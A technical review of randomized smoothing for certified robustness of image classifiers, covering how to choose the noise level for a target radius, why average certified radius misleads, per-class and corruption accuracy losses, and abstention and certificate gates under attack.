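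| 1.5 | 0 | 9.4 | **13.1** | 0 | **27.1** | 24.9 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 4.8 | **9.2** | 0 | 20.6 | **22.0** |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | **6.0** | 0 | 0 | **19.3** |

At r = 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5, the best noise level is σ = 1.0 with Gaussian training and σ = 0.5 with CAT-RS. At r = 0.75, the best level is 0.5 with Gaussian training and 0.25 with CAT-RS. Choosing σ = 1.0 from the Gaussian results and using it with CAT-RS would certify 31.0% of inputs at r = 1.0, compared with 38.5% at σ = 0.5.

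The shift happens because the two noise levels require different vote shares. Certifying r = 1.5 takes a vote share of 99.87% at σ = 0.5 but only 93.3% at σ = 1.0. CAT-RS almost triples the share of images that are classified correctly and meet the threshold at σ = 0.5, from 9.4% to 27.1%, but only roughly doubles it at σ = 1.0, from 13.1% to 24.9%. A training method that makes strong majorities nearly unanimous allows a smaller σ to reach the same radius. Sun and colleagues show that newer methods do this partly by sacrificing performance on hard images.

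Higher certified accuracy does not always lower the best noise level, though. In the same comparison, MACER and SmoothAdv beat Gaussian training at r = 1.5 by a wide margin, yet both still do better at σ = 1.0 than at 0.5 (23.8% against 19.2%, and 24.0% against 19.5%). Consistency training gives nearly the same result at both levels. SmoothMix and a new method by Sun and colleagues, like CAT-RS, do better at 0.5. The best σ therefore has to be measured again after any change in training.

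### Results with diffusion denoisers

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report results at fixed noise levels for the diffusion method of Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, as a baseline for a system that chooses σ separately for each input. They used 10,000 noisy copies. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Radius r | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **57.0** | 49.5 | 32.2 |
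| 0.75 | 35.3 | **38.2** | 25.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | **28.6** | 19.3 |
| 1.25 | 0 | **19.5** | 14.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | **11.2** | 10.3 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0 | **7.3** |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | **4.9** |

At r = 1.5, σ = 0.5 certifies slightly more inputs than σ = 1.0. But with 10,000 noisy copies per input, the largest radius σ = 0.5 can certify is 1.60, so σ = 1.0 certifies more inputs at r = 1.75. With 100,000 copies, that limit would rise to 1.91, and σ = 0.5 could also certify inputs at r = 1.75.

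The number of noisy copies may also be why σ = 0.5 beats σ = 0.25 by about three points at r = 0.75. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested the same pretrained denoiser and classifier with 100,000 copies, and got their best result at that radius, 45.3%, with σ = 0.25. Certifying a radius of 0.75, three times that σ, allows about 100 dissenting votes in 100,000 but only three in 10,000, so the rate of dissent can be more than three times as high with the larger sample. But clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 was also higher in the earlier test (88.1% against 86.6%), so sample size cannot account for the whole difference between the tests, and something else in the set-up probably changed too.

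On ImageNet, the diffusion method greatly raises certified accuracy but doesn't change which noise level is best. The table's noise-trained rows come from Cohen and colleagues, who used 100,000 noisy copies of each input, and the diffusion rows come from Sun, Mao and Vechev, who used 10,000.

| Base classifier | σ | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained | 0.25 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
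| Noise-trained | 0.5 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| Noise-trained | 1.0 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 1.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

The second test did not include σ = 0.25, but Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71.1% at r = 0.5 with that noise level. So for both kinds of classifier, the best level is 0.25 at r = 0.5, 0.5 at r = 1.0 and r = 1.5, and 1.0 at r = 2.0, where the smaller levels have reached their caps.

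The noise-trained results alone are weak evidence for this pattern. Each comes from 500 images and has a standard error of about two percentage points, and two of the gaps between neighbouring noise levels are only three points. The diffusion results give much stronger evidence for σ = 0.5 at r = 1.0, where it leads σ = 1.0 by 15 points, compared with four in the noise-trained results.

### Is there a rule for the ratio of σ to r?

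One possible rule is to set σ to some fraction of r. The ratio σ/r is at least the right quantity to compare across image sizes, because in Cohen and colleagues' averaging argument, doubling the resolution doubles both σ and the certified radius, leaving their ratio unchanged.

In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results above, the best σ for radii between 0.5 and 1.5 is always between r/3 and r. At the top of this range, the best σ is practically tied with another (43% against 42%, and 23.8% against 23.7%). Its lead is clearer when it is between 0.33r and 0.8r, which corresponds to vote-share thresholds between 99.87% and 89%.

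Part of this spread comes from the noise levels that researchers tested. Most papers use only 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the amount of computation required. When each level is double the last, the best level tested can be 40% above or 30% below the true optimum. Even if the ideal ratio were the same everywhere, the best ratios tested would differ by up to a factor of two.

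When two noise levels tie at a radius, the best σ for that radius can be roughly estimated from them. If certified accuracy falls about equally when the best σ is multiplied or divided by the same factor, the best σ is near the geometric mean of the two levels, which is 0.71 for 0.5 and 1.0. With Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, these levels tie at r = 1.0, which suggests a best σ of about 0.7r. With CAT-RS they would tie near r = 1.65, which suggests about 0.43r. These are guesses about noise levels that the experiments did not test, but they indicate that the training method also shifts the ideal ratio, so the coarse grid is not the only source of the spread.

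The best ratio of σ to r differs between datasets. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports results for plain randomized smoothing on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. At r = 0.5, certified accuracy is 85.6% at σ = 0.25, 90.2% at σ = 0.5 and 62.4% at σ = 1.0, so the best ratio is 1, compared with 0.5 or a near tie on CIFAR-10. The best σ is also 0.5 at r = 0.25 and r = 1.5, giving ratios of 2 and one third, so the best ratio varies by a factor of six within MNIST. Some of this may reflect a weak baseline, because consistency training reaches 98.0% on MNIST at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5.

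The best ratio of σ to r varies even more outside images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that flag malicious network traffic, with 200 noisy copies and much smaller target radii. With ordinary Gaussian noise at r = 0.05, certified accuracy on one dataset is 4% at σ = 0.25, 18% at σ = 0.5 and 23% at σ = 1.0. On another dataset, with a different language model, it is 98%, 81% and 33% at the same noise levels. The best σ is 20 times r in the first case and five times r in the second. Both values are at the edge of the range tested, so the optimum may lie outside it.

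The best noise level also depends on the type of noise. In the same paper, adapting the noise to the structure of the traffic data raises certified accuracy on the first dataset to 76%, 79% and 67%, and the best level becomes 0.5.

The range from r/3 to r is therefore a reasonable place to start searching for σ on natural images at these radii. The lower part is more promising with strong modern training and many noise samples per input. This range may not carry over to a new problem. A diffusion denoiser makes a finer search easier because trying a new σ requires no training, only certification.

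### Why average certified radius is the wrong score

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. ACR doesn't measure how many inputs are certified at a given attack radius r, so the σ with the highest ACR may not certify the most inputs at r. If the threat model sets r = 0.5, an input with a radius of 0.6 is as well protected as one with a radius of 3, and an input with a radius of 0.4 is not certified at r. ACR nevertheless counts the excess radius of the first two inputs and includes the third input's 0.4 in the average.

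Choosing the noise level with the highest ACR can reduce certified accuracy at r = 0.5. The table shows the size of this loss in the CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues by comparing that level with the best one for r = 0.5.

| Training | ACR at σ = 0.25 | ACR at σ = 0.5 | ACR at σ = 1.0 | Certified at r = 0.5 with the highest-ACR level | Best certified accuracy at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
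| Gaussian | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 | 45.7% (σ = 0.5) | 50.0% (σ = 0.25) |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 | 37.2% (σ = 1.0) | 58.8% (σ = 0.25) |

With CAT-RS, choosing σ by ACR would leave more than a third of the certifiable images without a certificate. This method gives the same σ for every target radius, so its choice can also be too low. With Gaussian training, it gives σ = 0.5, which certifies 9.4% of images at r = 1.5, while σ = 1.0 certifies 13.1%.

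The problem arises because Φ⁻¹ climbs steeply as the vote share approaches 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising a vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to ACR as raising one from zero to 0.76. They also prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough noisy copies.

Their example has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so its votes are unanimous and it is right half the time. The other gives the correct class 90% of the vote on every input. The first has the higher ACR with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the second with 100 (0.756 against 0.750), and the first again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). At a target radius of 0.5, the threshold is 69.1%, so with 200 copies the second classifier correctly certifies practically every input, while the first correctly certifies half.

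A method with a record ACR may have lower certified accuracy than an older one at the radius a particular user cares about. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that modified the model and claimed a record result. Eight of these reported ACR, and seven based their claim on it without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun and colleagues recommend fixing the radius first and then reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels. It is safer to choose σ on a separate set of images, because the best of several scores on the same test images tends to be slightly too high.

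They also recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares, measured with many noisy copies of each input. For a given σ, this distribution gives the certified accuracy at every radius r, which is the share of inputs that are correctly labelled and have a lower bound of at least Φ(r/σ). One certification run per noise level is then enough to choose σ for any target radius. A test that stops as soon as it has decided a single radius is faster, but it has to be run again if the radius changes.

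## What does the noise cost on inputs nobody has attacked?

Most users of a deployed classifier are not attackers, and for them a higher σ mainly means more mistakes. On ImageNet, the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained classifiers fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0. Some classes and kinds of image lose far more accuracy than others.

Suppose two images of different classes are an L2 distance D apart. Even the best possible classifier for telling these two images apart misclassifies a fraction Φ(−D/(2σ)) of their noisy copies. For D = 2, this is 2.3% at σ = 0.5 and 16% at σ = 1.0. The majority vote is still right at both noise levels, so noise alone does not reduce clean accuracy here.

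Real tasks are harder because noise hides the fine detail that separates similar classes. If a cat image looks like a typical dog without that detail, the network will label most of its noisy copies "dog". Drawing more copies won't help, because most of those will be labeled "dog" too.

### Voting shrinks enclosed regions

A base classifier divides the input space into decision regions, one for each class, and voting can move the boundaries between them. A flat boundary stays where it is, because a point on it has half its noisy copies on each side. A boundary that bends around a class moves inwards. At the tip of a right-angled corner in two dimensions, only a quarter of the copies land inside the corner, so the class loses the vote there. Along the corner's diagonal, the class wins only at points more than 0.77σ from the tip.

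Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove general versions of this. For a class with an enclosed region, they take the smallest ball that contains the region, with radius R. The smoothed region always fits inside the smoothed ball, so it must disappear if the smoothed ball does. The centre of the ball gets the largest vote share, and once the centre loses, nothing is left. In d dimensions the noise has a typical norm of σ√d, so most copies of the centre fall outside the ball once σ exceeds about R/√d. With c classes, the theorem guarantees that the region has vanished when

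σ > R · √(c/d)

For two classes and R = 1, the exact vanishing point falls from σ = 1.48 in one dimension to 0.65 in three, about 0.14 in 50, and 0.018 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

A region that extends forever in some directions shrinks back from its narrow end but does not vanish. Mohapatra and colleagues model such a region as a cone and prove that its tip moves inward by a distance proportional to σ. With two classes, this happens to any cone narrower than a half-space. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it happens at least to cones whose sides are up to 83° from the axis, which are almost flat.

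They also apply the ball argument to real images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, every valid image lies within √d/2 of a uniform mid-grey image. They conclude that if a class's region lies inside that ball, no input can be certified for that class at σ ≥ 0.708, whatever the resolution. The exact limit for images is lower, about 0.5, because the norm of the noise hardly varies in so many dimensions.

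However, in the paper's own experiments at σ = 1.0, the networks still classify some images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes correctly. The regions of noise-trained networks must therefore extend far beyond the valid pixel range. This makes sense because at σ = 1.0 practically all the noisy training images lie outside the ball, and the network learns to label them. The theorems explain why compact, surrounded classes are affected most, but they do not predict the σ at which a trained network stops classifying any images from a class correctly.

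### Some classes lose far more than others

Mohapatra and colleagues measured accuracy for each CIFAR-10 class, in per cent. The networks without noise training are pretrained ones that they smoothed without changes.

| σ | Worst class, noise-trained | Best class, noise-trained | Median class, no noise training | Best class, no noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | 96 |
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 15 | 100 |
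| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0 | 98 |
| 1.0 | 20.8 | 72.8 | – | – |

With noise training, the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes doubles from 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.0. Cats are the worst class at both levels. Without noise training, the network gives nearly every noisy image the same label at σ = 0.5, so one class scores 98% and at least three quarters of the classes score zero.

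Noise training helps because it expands the regions of compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinkage. Training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 55% to 68% at σ = 0.25, but only from 22% to 28% at σ = 1.0. Using 50 copies made things worse, and at σ = 0.5 one class fell to 0%. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that at high noise some compact classes can expand too far and take over the regions of others.

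### Training for larger radii sacrifices hard images

The loss of accuracy also depends on the training method. Sun and colleagues plotted the vote share of the correct class for CIFAR-10 images. Compared with Gaussian training, the newer methods left more images with shares close to 1, but also more with shares close to 0. Sun and colleagues report that 20–50% of images have a share below one half, depending on the noise level. These images cannot be correctly certified at any radius, and the smoothed classifier usually mislabels them. Based on the reported accuracies, they make up 18.7% of images with Gaussian training and 23.7% with CAT-RS at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1.0, the shares rise to 48.5% and 56.8%.

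In measurements at σ = 0.5, Gaussian training gave images that the vote already classified correctly less than half as much influence on the network's weights as misclassified images. CAT-RS gave the correctly classified images more than four times as much influence as the misclassified ones.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether neglecting hard images is enough to produce the gains, by discarding them partway through Gaussian training. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at r = 0.5 rose from 50.0% to 53.7%, and clean accuracy barely changed. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at r = 1.0 rose from 23.8% to 28.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8%. They warn that a face recognition system trained to maximise average radius could score well without ever learning some people's faces.

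### Is the loss due to noisy training or to voting?

Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, tried to separate the accuracy lost to noise training from the accuracy lost to voting. They gave the MNIST digits random labels, so that similar images often had different labels, and trained networks to memorise them. Without noise, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. With noise training, this accuracy fell steadily as σ rose, even when the network classified each image only once. Voting lowered it further. Noise training can therefore prevent a network from learning distinctions it would otherwise learn.

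Their explanation uses an idealised classifier trained with noise. Each training image adds weight to its own label at the points around it, in proportion to the noise density there, and the classifier gives every point the label with the most total weight. Above a certain σ, the classifier mislabels an image surrounded by images of another class.

This threshold probably explains little of the loss on real photographs. In a training set of 50,000 images, neighbours can outweigh an image's own label only if at least one is within 4.65σ of it. At σ = 0.5 that is a distance of 2.3, or a typical difference of 11 brightness levels per colour value on CIFAR-10. Few pairs of different photographs are likely to be that similar. Yet Gao and colleagues found that accuracy on the training images fell towards test accuracy on all four of their datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This drop is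 more likely to occur because real networks struggle to fit so many noisy images.

On real data the two losses can't simply be added up, because voting without noise training costs almost all of the clean accuracy.

### How much of the loss have denoisers removed?

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a pretrained denoiser instead of training the classifier on noisy images, and reached a clean ImageNet accuracy of 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. That is 16 to 20 points above the 2019 results, but some of the gain comes from a better classifier, which scored 88.6% without smoothing. Smoothing lowered its accuracy by 6, 12 and 29 points. The 2019 network had a median class accuracy of 78% without smoothing and lost roughly 10, 20 and 33 points. By this rough comparison, denoising removed about 40% of the loss at the two lower noise levels and much less at σ = 1.0.

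The remaining loss comes partly from the denoiser's mistakes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* shows that the denoised image equals the clean one plus σ times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, and the difference grows with σ. Retraining the classifier on denoised images raises clean accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 models with the best certified accuracy at r = 1.0, clean accuracy was 62.0% with the original classifier, 72.8% after ordinary retraining, and 75.2% after retraining on noise chosen to make the denoised images especially misleading.

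The accuracy loss also depends on the task. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) adds noise to the image input of a classifier that takes both an image and text. With a denoiser and unaltered text, accuracy fell from 100% to 92% at σ = 0.5 and 89% at σ = 1.0, a much smaller drop than on ImageNet.

### Fog, blur and low contrast

Standard test images are mostly clear, so clean accuracy can overstate how well a system will do in ordinary use. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced CAT-RS, tested smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of artificial degradation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity. The MACER method trains directly for larger certified radii.

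| Degradation | Gaussian training | MACER | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| JPEG compression | 67.8 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
| Snow | 67.0 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| Defocus blur | 64.8 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Fog | 52.4 | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| Low contrast | 39.4 | 42.8 | 37.8 |
| Mean of all 15 | 64.4 | 68.8 | 70.1 |

Gaussian training and CAT-RS are almost equal on clean images but nine points apart on blurred ones. Part of that gap may disappear with better training, because the Gaussian baseline is weaker than the one Sun and colleagues used, which scored 81.3% on clean images. Each figure for a degradation comes from only 100 images per severity level, so differences of a few points mean little. Every method has losses in fog and low contrast that are much too large to be due to chance.

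Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. Most of the variation in a natural image is in its coarse patterns, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale and so mainly obscures fine detail. Training with noise therefore makes a network tolerant of changes to fine detail but leaves it sensitive to changes in coarse patterns, such as those caused by fog and low contrast. When they added wave patterns of equal L2 norm to CIFAR-10 images, coarse waves reduced the average certified radius far more than fine ones did. Networks trained for robustness without smoothing stayed fairly accurate on the same degradations, so the images were not simply too hard to classify.

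On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.600 on clean images, 0.174 with defocus blur, 0.027 with low contrast and 0.013 in fog. These averages limit certified accuracy, because every image correctly certified at r = 0.5 adds at least 0.5 to the total being averaged. At most 2.6% of the foggy images and 5.4% of the low-contrast ones could therefore be correctly certified at that radius. Training on images with randomly altered coarse and fine patterns raised the average radius in fog only to about 0.04.

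Both studies used one noise level per dataset, so they don't show how fast these losses grow with σ. Noise at σ = 0.25 should hide roughly as much in half-contrast images as noise at σ = 0.5 does at full contrast, because halving the contrast halves the distance between any two images. A σ that seems acceptable on clear images may therefore be too high for a camera often used in haze. Both studies also used noise-trained networks, so a system with a pretrained denoiser needs its own test.

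### What to measure at each noise level

A developer comparing noise levels should measure accuracy for each class and each common kind of degradation, at every candidate σ. Labelled images from the system's own cameras or users, if available, are better for this than images with artificial fog. Running the unsmoothed classifier on the same images shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from smoothing and how much from the degradation.

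These tests need only predictions, not certificates, so running them on 50,000 ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies of each takes about two hours at the 2019 speed. The usual sample of 500 ImageNet images is far too small to measure accuracy by class because it contains, on average, one image for every two classes. Even with 50 images per class, the standard error for a single class can reach seven percentage points. The worst of 1,000 classes will look bad partly by chance, so its accuracy should be checked on fresh images before it is used to choose σ.

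The vote share of the correct class is also worth recording for every image. Two noise levels with the same accuracy can differ in how many images are classified correctly by only a narrow margin, and a little fog could cause the classifier to get those images wrong.

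## When does the classifier abstain, and can an attacker make it do so?

A smoothed classifier abstains when the votes are too close to determine a winner, or when it must certify its answer and the votes don't support the required certificate. An attacker can cause either with a small perturbation. Guaranteeing an answer under attack therefore requires a larger certified radius than guaranteeing that the label stays the same, and the best σ can differ between the two guarantees.

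### Three rules for abstaining

PREDICT abstains when the top two classes are nearly tied, CERTIFY abstains when it cannot show that one class has a majority, and a certificate gate abstains when it cannot show a certified radius of at least r. The table gives the number of votes each rule requires at α = 0.001 when only two classes receive votes.

| Rule | Votes needed from 100 copies | Votes needed from 100,000 copies |
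|---|---|---|
| PREDICT | 67 | about 50,520 |
| CERTIFY | 66 | about 50,490 |
| Gate at r = 0.5, with σ = 0.5 | 95 | about 84,490 |

At n = 100, PREDICT needs one more vote than CERTIFY to avoid abstaining, because PREDICT's test is two-sided. But it is more lenient than CERTIFY when the votes scatter over many classes, because it compares only the top two. If the leading class had 44 votes, the runner-up had 16, and the other 40 were spread thinly, PREDICT would return the leading class. CERTIFY would abstain, because 44 votes out of 100 are not a majority.

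### Abstention without an attack

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. (One sentence in the paper's appendix gives 4% for 10,000 copies, but the table it describes gives 1%.)

Most of the abstentions at n = 100 were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Raising n to 10,000 cut abstentions by 11 percentage points, but correct labels rose by only four points, from 65% to 69%, while wrong labels rose by seven. Of the labels that PREDICT returned, about 74% were correct with 100 copies and 70% with 10,000. A small n therefore reduces accuracy on unattacked images only slightly.

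More noise pushes vote shares towards a tie, so abstentions increase with σ. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with a model that predicts whether a patient is high-risk from medical insurance records. They rescaled the inputs, so σ is in standard deviations of each feature, and used α = 0.01. As σ increased from 0.1 to 1.0, abstentions rose from 0.09% to 8.12% with 1,000 noisy copies of each input, and from 0.03% to 3.63% with 5,000.

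At σ = 1.0, using five times as many copies cut abstentions by a factor of 2.24, the square root of five. Sampling error shrinks at the same rate, and so does the range of vote shares for which the classifier abstains. The ImageNet abstention rates fit this too, falling by a factor of three or four for each tenfold increase in n.

A certificate gate abstains far more often. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports certified coverage for a noise-trained ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.5, using 1,950 copies per certificate. CERTIFY alone would abstain on 21% of images, a gate at r = 0.5 on 45%, and a gate at r = 0.75 on 54%. Extra copies reduce abstentions much less for a gate than for PREDICT, because most of the images the gate rejects have vote shares well below the threshold.

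### A gate sees the attacked input

Tests normally compute certificates on clean images. A deployed system only has the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered, so a gate has to compute its certificate on that image.

If the received image has a certified radius of at least r, the smoothed classifier returns the same class everywhere within r of it, and the original image lies within that distance. A label that passes the gate is therefore the label the original image would have received, apart from the small failure probability α. This argument requires distance to be the same in both directions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out that some attacks on text lack this symmetry, so if an attacker can only insert words, the defender has to certify against deletions.

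The attacker can still try to close the gate. Recall that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share p changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance (in mathematical terms, it is 1/σ-Lipschitz). Multiplying by σ gives

σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖

The two terms in Φ⁻¹ are the certified radii at the attacked and clean inputs. A perturbation of norm r can therefore lower the radius by at most r, and swapping the two inputs shows that it can raise the radius by at most r. Cohen and colleagues note that the same Lipschitz bound holds for the noise-averaged value of any function between 0 and 1.

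A gate set at r is therefore sure to open under attack only if the clean radius is at least 2r. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 90%, the clean radius of 0.64 opens a gate at r = 0.5. An attack of norm 0.5 can cut the radius to 0.14, which closes the gate even though the smoothed label has not changed. Ruling this out requires a clean vote share of at least 97.7%.

When the radius is below 2r, an attack can always succeed against a linear classifier with exact probabilities, because moving straight towards the boundary reduces the radius by the full length of the move. Against a neural network, the attack may fail, because even the worst direction may reduce the radius by less than the formula allows.

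Sampling slightly increases the required clean radius, because the gate uses a lower bound on the vote share. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5 with 100,000 copies, the true clean radius must be about 1.015 instead of 1.0 for the gate to open on 99.9% of attacked queries.

### A lower gate

The gate's threshold does not have to equal r. Suppose that the system returns a label whenever the certified radius at the received input is at least t, for some t between 0 and r. The Lipschitz bound then gives two conditions on the clean radius R:

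- the gate stays open under every attack of norm r if R ≥ r + t
- no attack of norm r can get a changed label through the gate if R > r − t

The second condition holds because any other class has a vote share of at most 1 − p_A at the clean input, so its "radius" there is at most −R. An attack can raise this to at most r − R, which is below t.

The table applies these conditions to the CIFAR-10 classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5.

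| Gate threshold t | Correct label returned without an attack | Correct label guaranteed under attack | Clean radius that rules out a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CERTIFY alone) | 66% | 43% | above 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 32% | above 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 22% | any |

Raising the threshold protects more inputs against a changed label but withholds more correct answers, with or without an attack. At t = 0.5, the system can guarantee a correct answer under attack for only half as many images as with no gate.

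The middle row is an instance of a general result from Tramèr (2021), *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A robust classifier has to label every attacked version of an input correctly. A robust detector has to label the clean input correctly, but may reject an attacked version instead of labelling it correctly. Tramèr proves that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at distance ε, and vice versa, with the same guaranteed error rate.

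The detector labels the received input and rejects it if any point within ε/2 has a different label. Suppose it accepts both a clean input and an attacked input at distance ε from it. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so it shares a label with each, and the two inputs must have the same label. A gate at t = r/2 does the same with certificates. On the classifier in the table, the gate therefore detects or correctly labels every attack of norm 0.5 on the 55% of images that are correctly certified at 0.25.

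The construction in the other direction turns a detector robust at ε into a classifier robust at ε/2. If the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of that input for a point the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. The search always succeeds because the clean input is one such point. Any point it finds is within ε of the clean input, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. This search is usually impractical with a neural network, but the proof shows that a detector cannot be much more robust than the best possible classifier. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

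The certified radius a clean input needs depends on whether the system may abstain under attack. Rejecting an attacked input counts as success for Tramèr's detector, so a certified radius of half the attack radius r is enough. If the system has to keep answering under attack, the clean input needs a certified radius of 2r with a gate at r, or 1.5r with a gate at r/2.

### Which noise level suits a gate?

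A developer who wants a gate to stay open under attack should compare certified accuracy at r + t instead of r. For a gate at r, r + t is 2r. The table makes this comparison for r = 0.5, using CIFAR-10 results from Sun and colleagues' *Dual Randomized Smoothing* for a diffusion denoiser with 10,000 noisy copies.

| Correct label guaranteed under attacks of norm 0.5 | Clean radius needed | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
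|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.5 | **57.0%** | 49.5% | 32.2% |
| Gate at 0.25 | 0.75 | 35.3% | **38.2%** | 25.2% |
| Gate at 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% | **28.6%** | 19.3% |

Without a gate, σ = 0.25 leads by more than seven points, but σ = 0.5 is best with a gate at 0.5. The best noise level changes the same way on ImageNet, from 0.25 at a radius of 0.5 to 0.5 at a radius of 1.0.

The zero for σ = 0.25 comes from the sampling cap, which is a radius of 0.80 with 10,000 copies. The gate only has to measure a radius of 0.5, which is possible at this noise level, and it may well stay open on many attacked images, although the test could not prove it. A proof would take at least 218,000 copies per image. That is feasible as a one-off test on clean images, even if it is too slow for every query, and a developer who prefers σ = 0.25 for other reasons should run it before ruling that level out.

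If attacks are rare and the system can tolerate refusing attacked inputs, σ = 0.25 is also the better choice with a gate. It returns a correct label for 57.0% of clean images, compared with 49.5% at σ = 0.5, and changed labels cannot pass the gate at either noise level. The reason to choose σ = 0.5 is to keep the system available during an attack.

The starting range suggested earlier for σ, r/3 to r, assumes that r is the radius being certified. For a gate at r that must stay open, the corresponding range is 2r/3 to 2r.

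### Forcing PREDICT to abstain

An attacker can also make a system without a gate abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius can leave the correct class with just over half of the vote and another class with just under half. The smoothed label has not changed, but PREDICT will usually abstain because the sampled votes are too close to establish which class is ahead. They did not measure how often an actual attack achieves this. They suggest certifying a radius within which the leading class keeps a margin over the others.

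With 100 noisy copies and two classes, PREDICT returns a label only if one class gets at least 67 votes, which happens about half the time when its true vote share is roughly two thirds. By the Lipschitz bound, keeping the share at least that high under an attack of norm r requires a clean radius of about r + 0.43σ. The extra term falls to 0.13σ with 1,000 copies and 0.04σ with 10,000.

| Clean radius needed for r = 0.5 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
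|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| σ = 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

A high σ with a small n is therefore a poor combination. Certified accuracy at r = 0.5 may look acceptable at σ = 1.0, but if the system answers queries with 100 copies, an attacker could make it abstain on many of the inputs counted as correct in that accuracy. The low abstention rates on unattacked ImageNet images do not reflect this risk.

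Unlike a gate, PREDICT can easily counter forced abstentions by drawing more copies when the vote is close. The attacker then has to bring the vote much nearer to an exact tie. With 100 copies, PREDICT usually abstains when the vote share is between about 34% and 66%, while with 10,000 the range is only about 48.4% to 51.6%.

### Cheaper gates with proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* introduces a proxy certificate to avoid computing a full certificate for every query. The proxy is a quick check that approximates the full certificate and has a limited error rate.

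The system first picks a label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. It then adds noise to the input once more, runs the network, and approves the label if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold. This takes 51 runs, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary certificate in the same experiments.

To set the threshold, the developer collects a few hundred unlabelled clean images and runs the full certificate on each. Only images without a certificate can produce a false approval. The developer adds noise to each image once and finds the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves sufficiently few of the uncertified ones. With m calibration images and a tolerated error rate τ, the condition is

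(1 + number of uncertified images approved)/(m + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ)

The right-hand side is smaller than τ to allow for an attack. The proxy's chance of approving an image is an average over Gaussian noise, so the Lipschitz bound applies to it. An attack of norm r can raise the average error rate from the right-hand side to at most τ.

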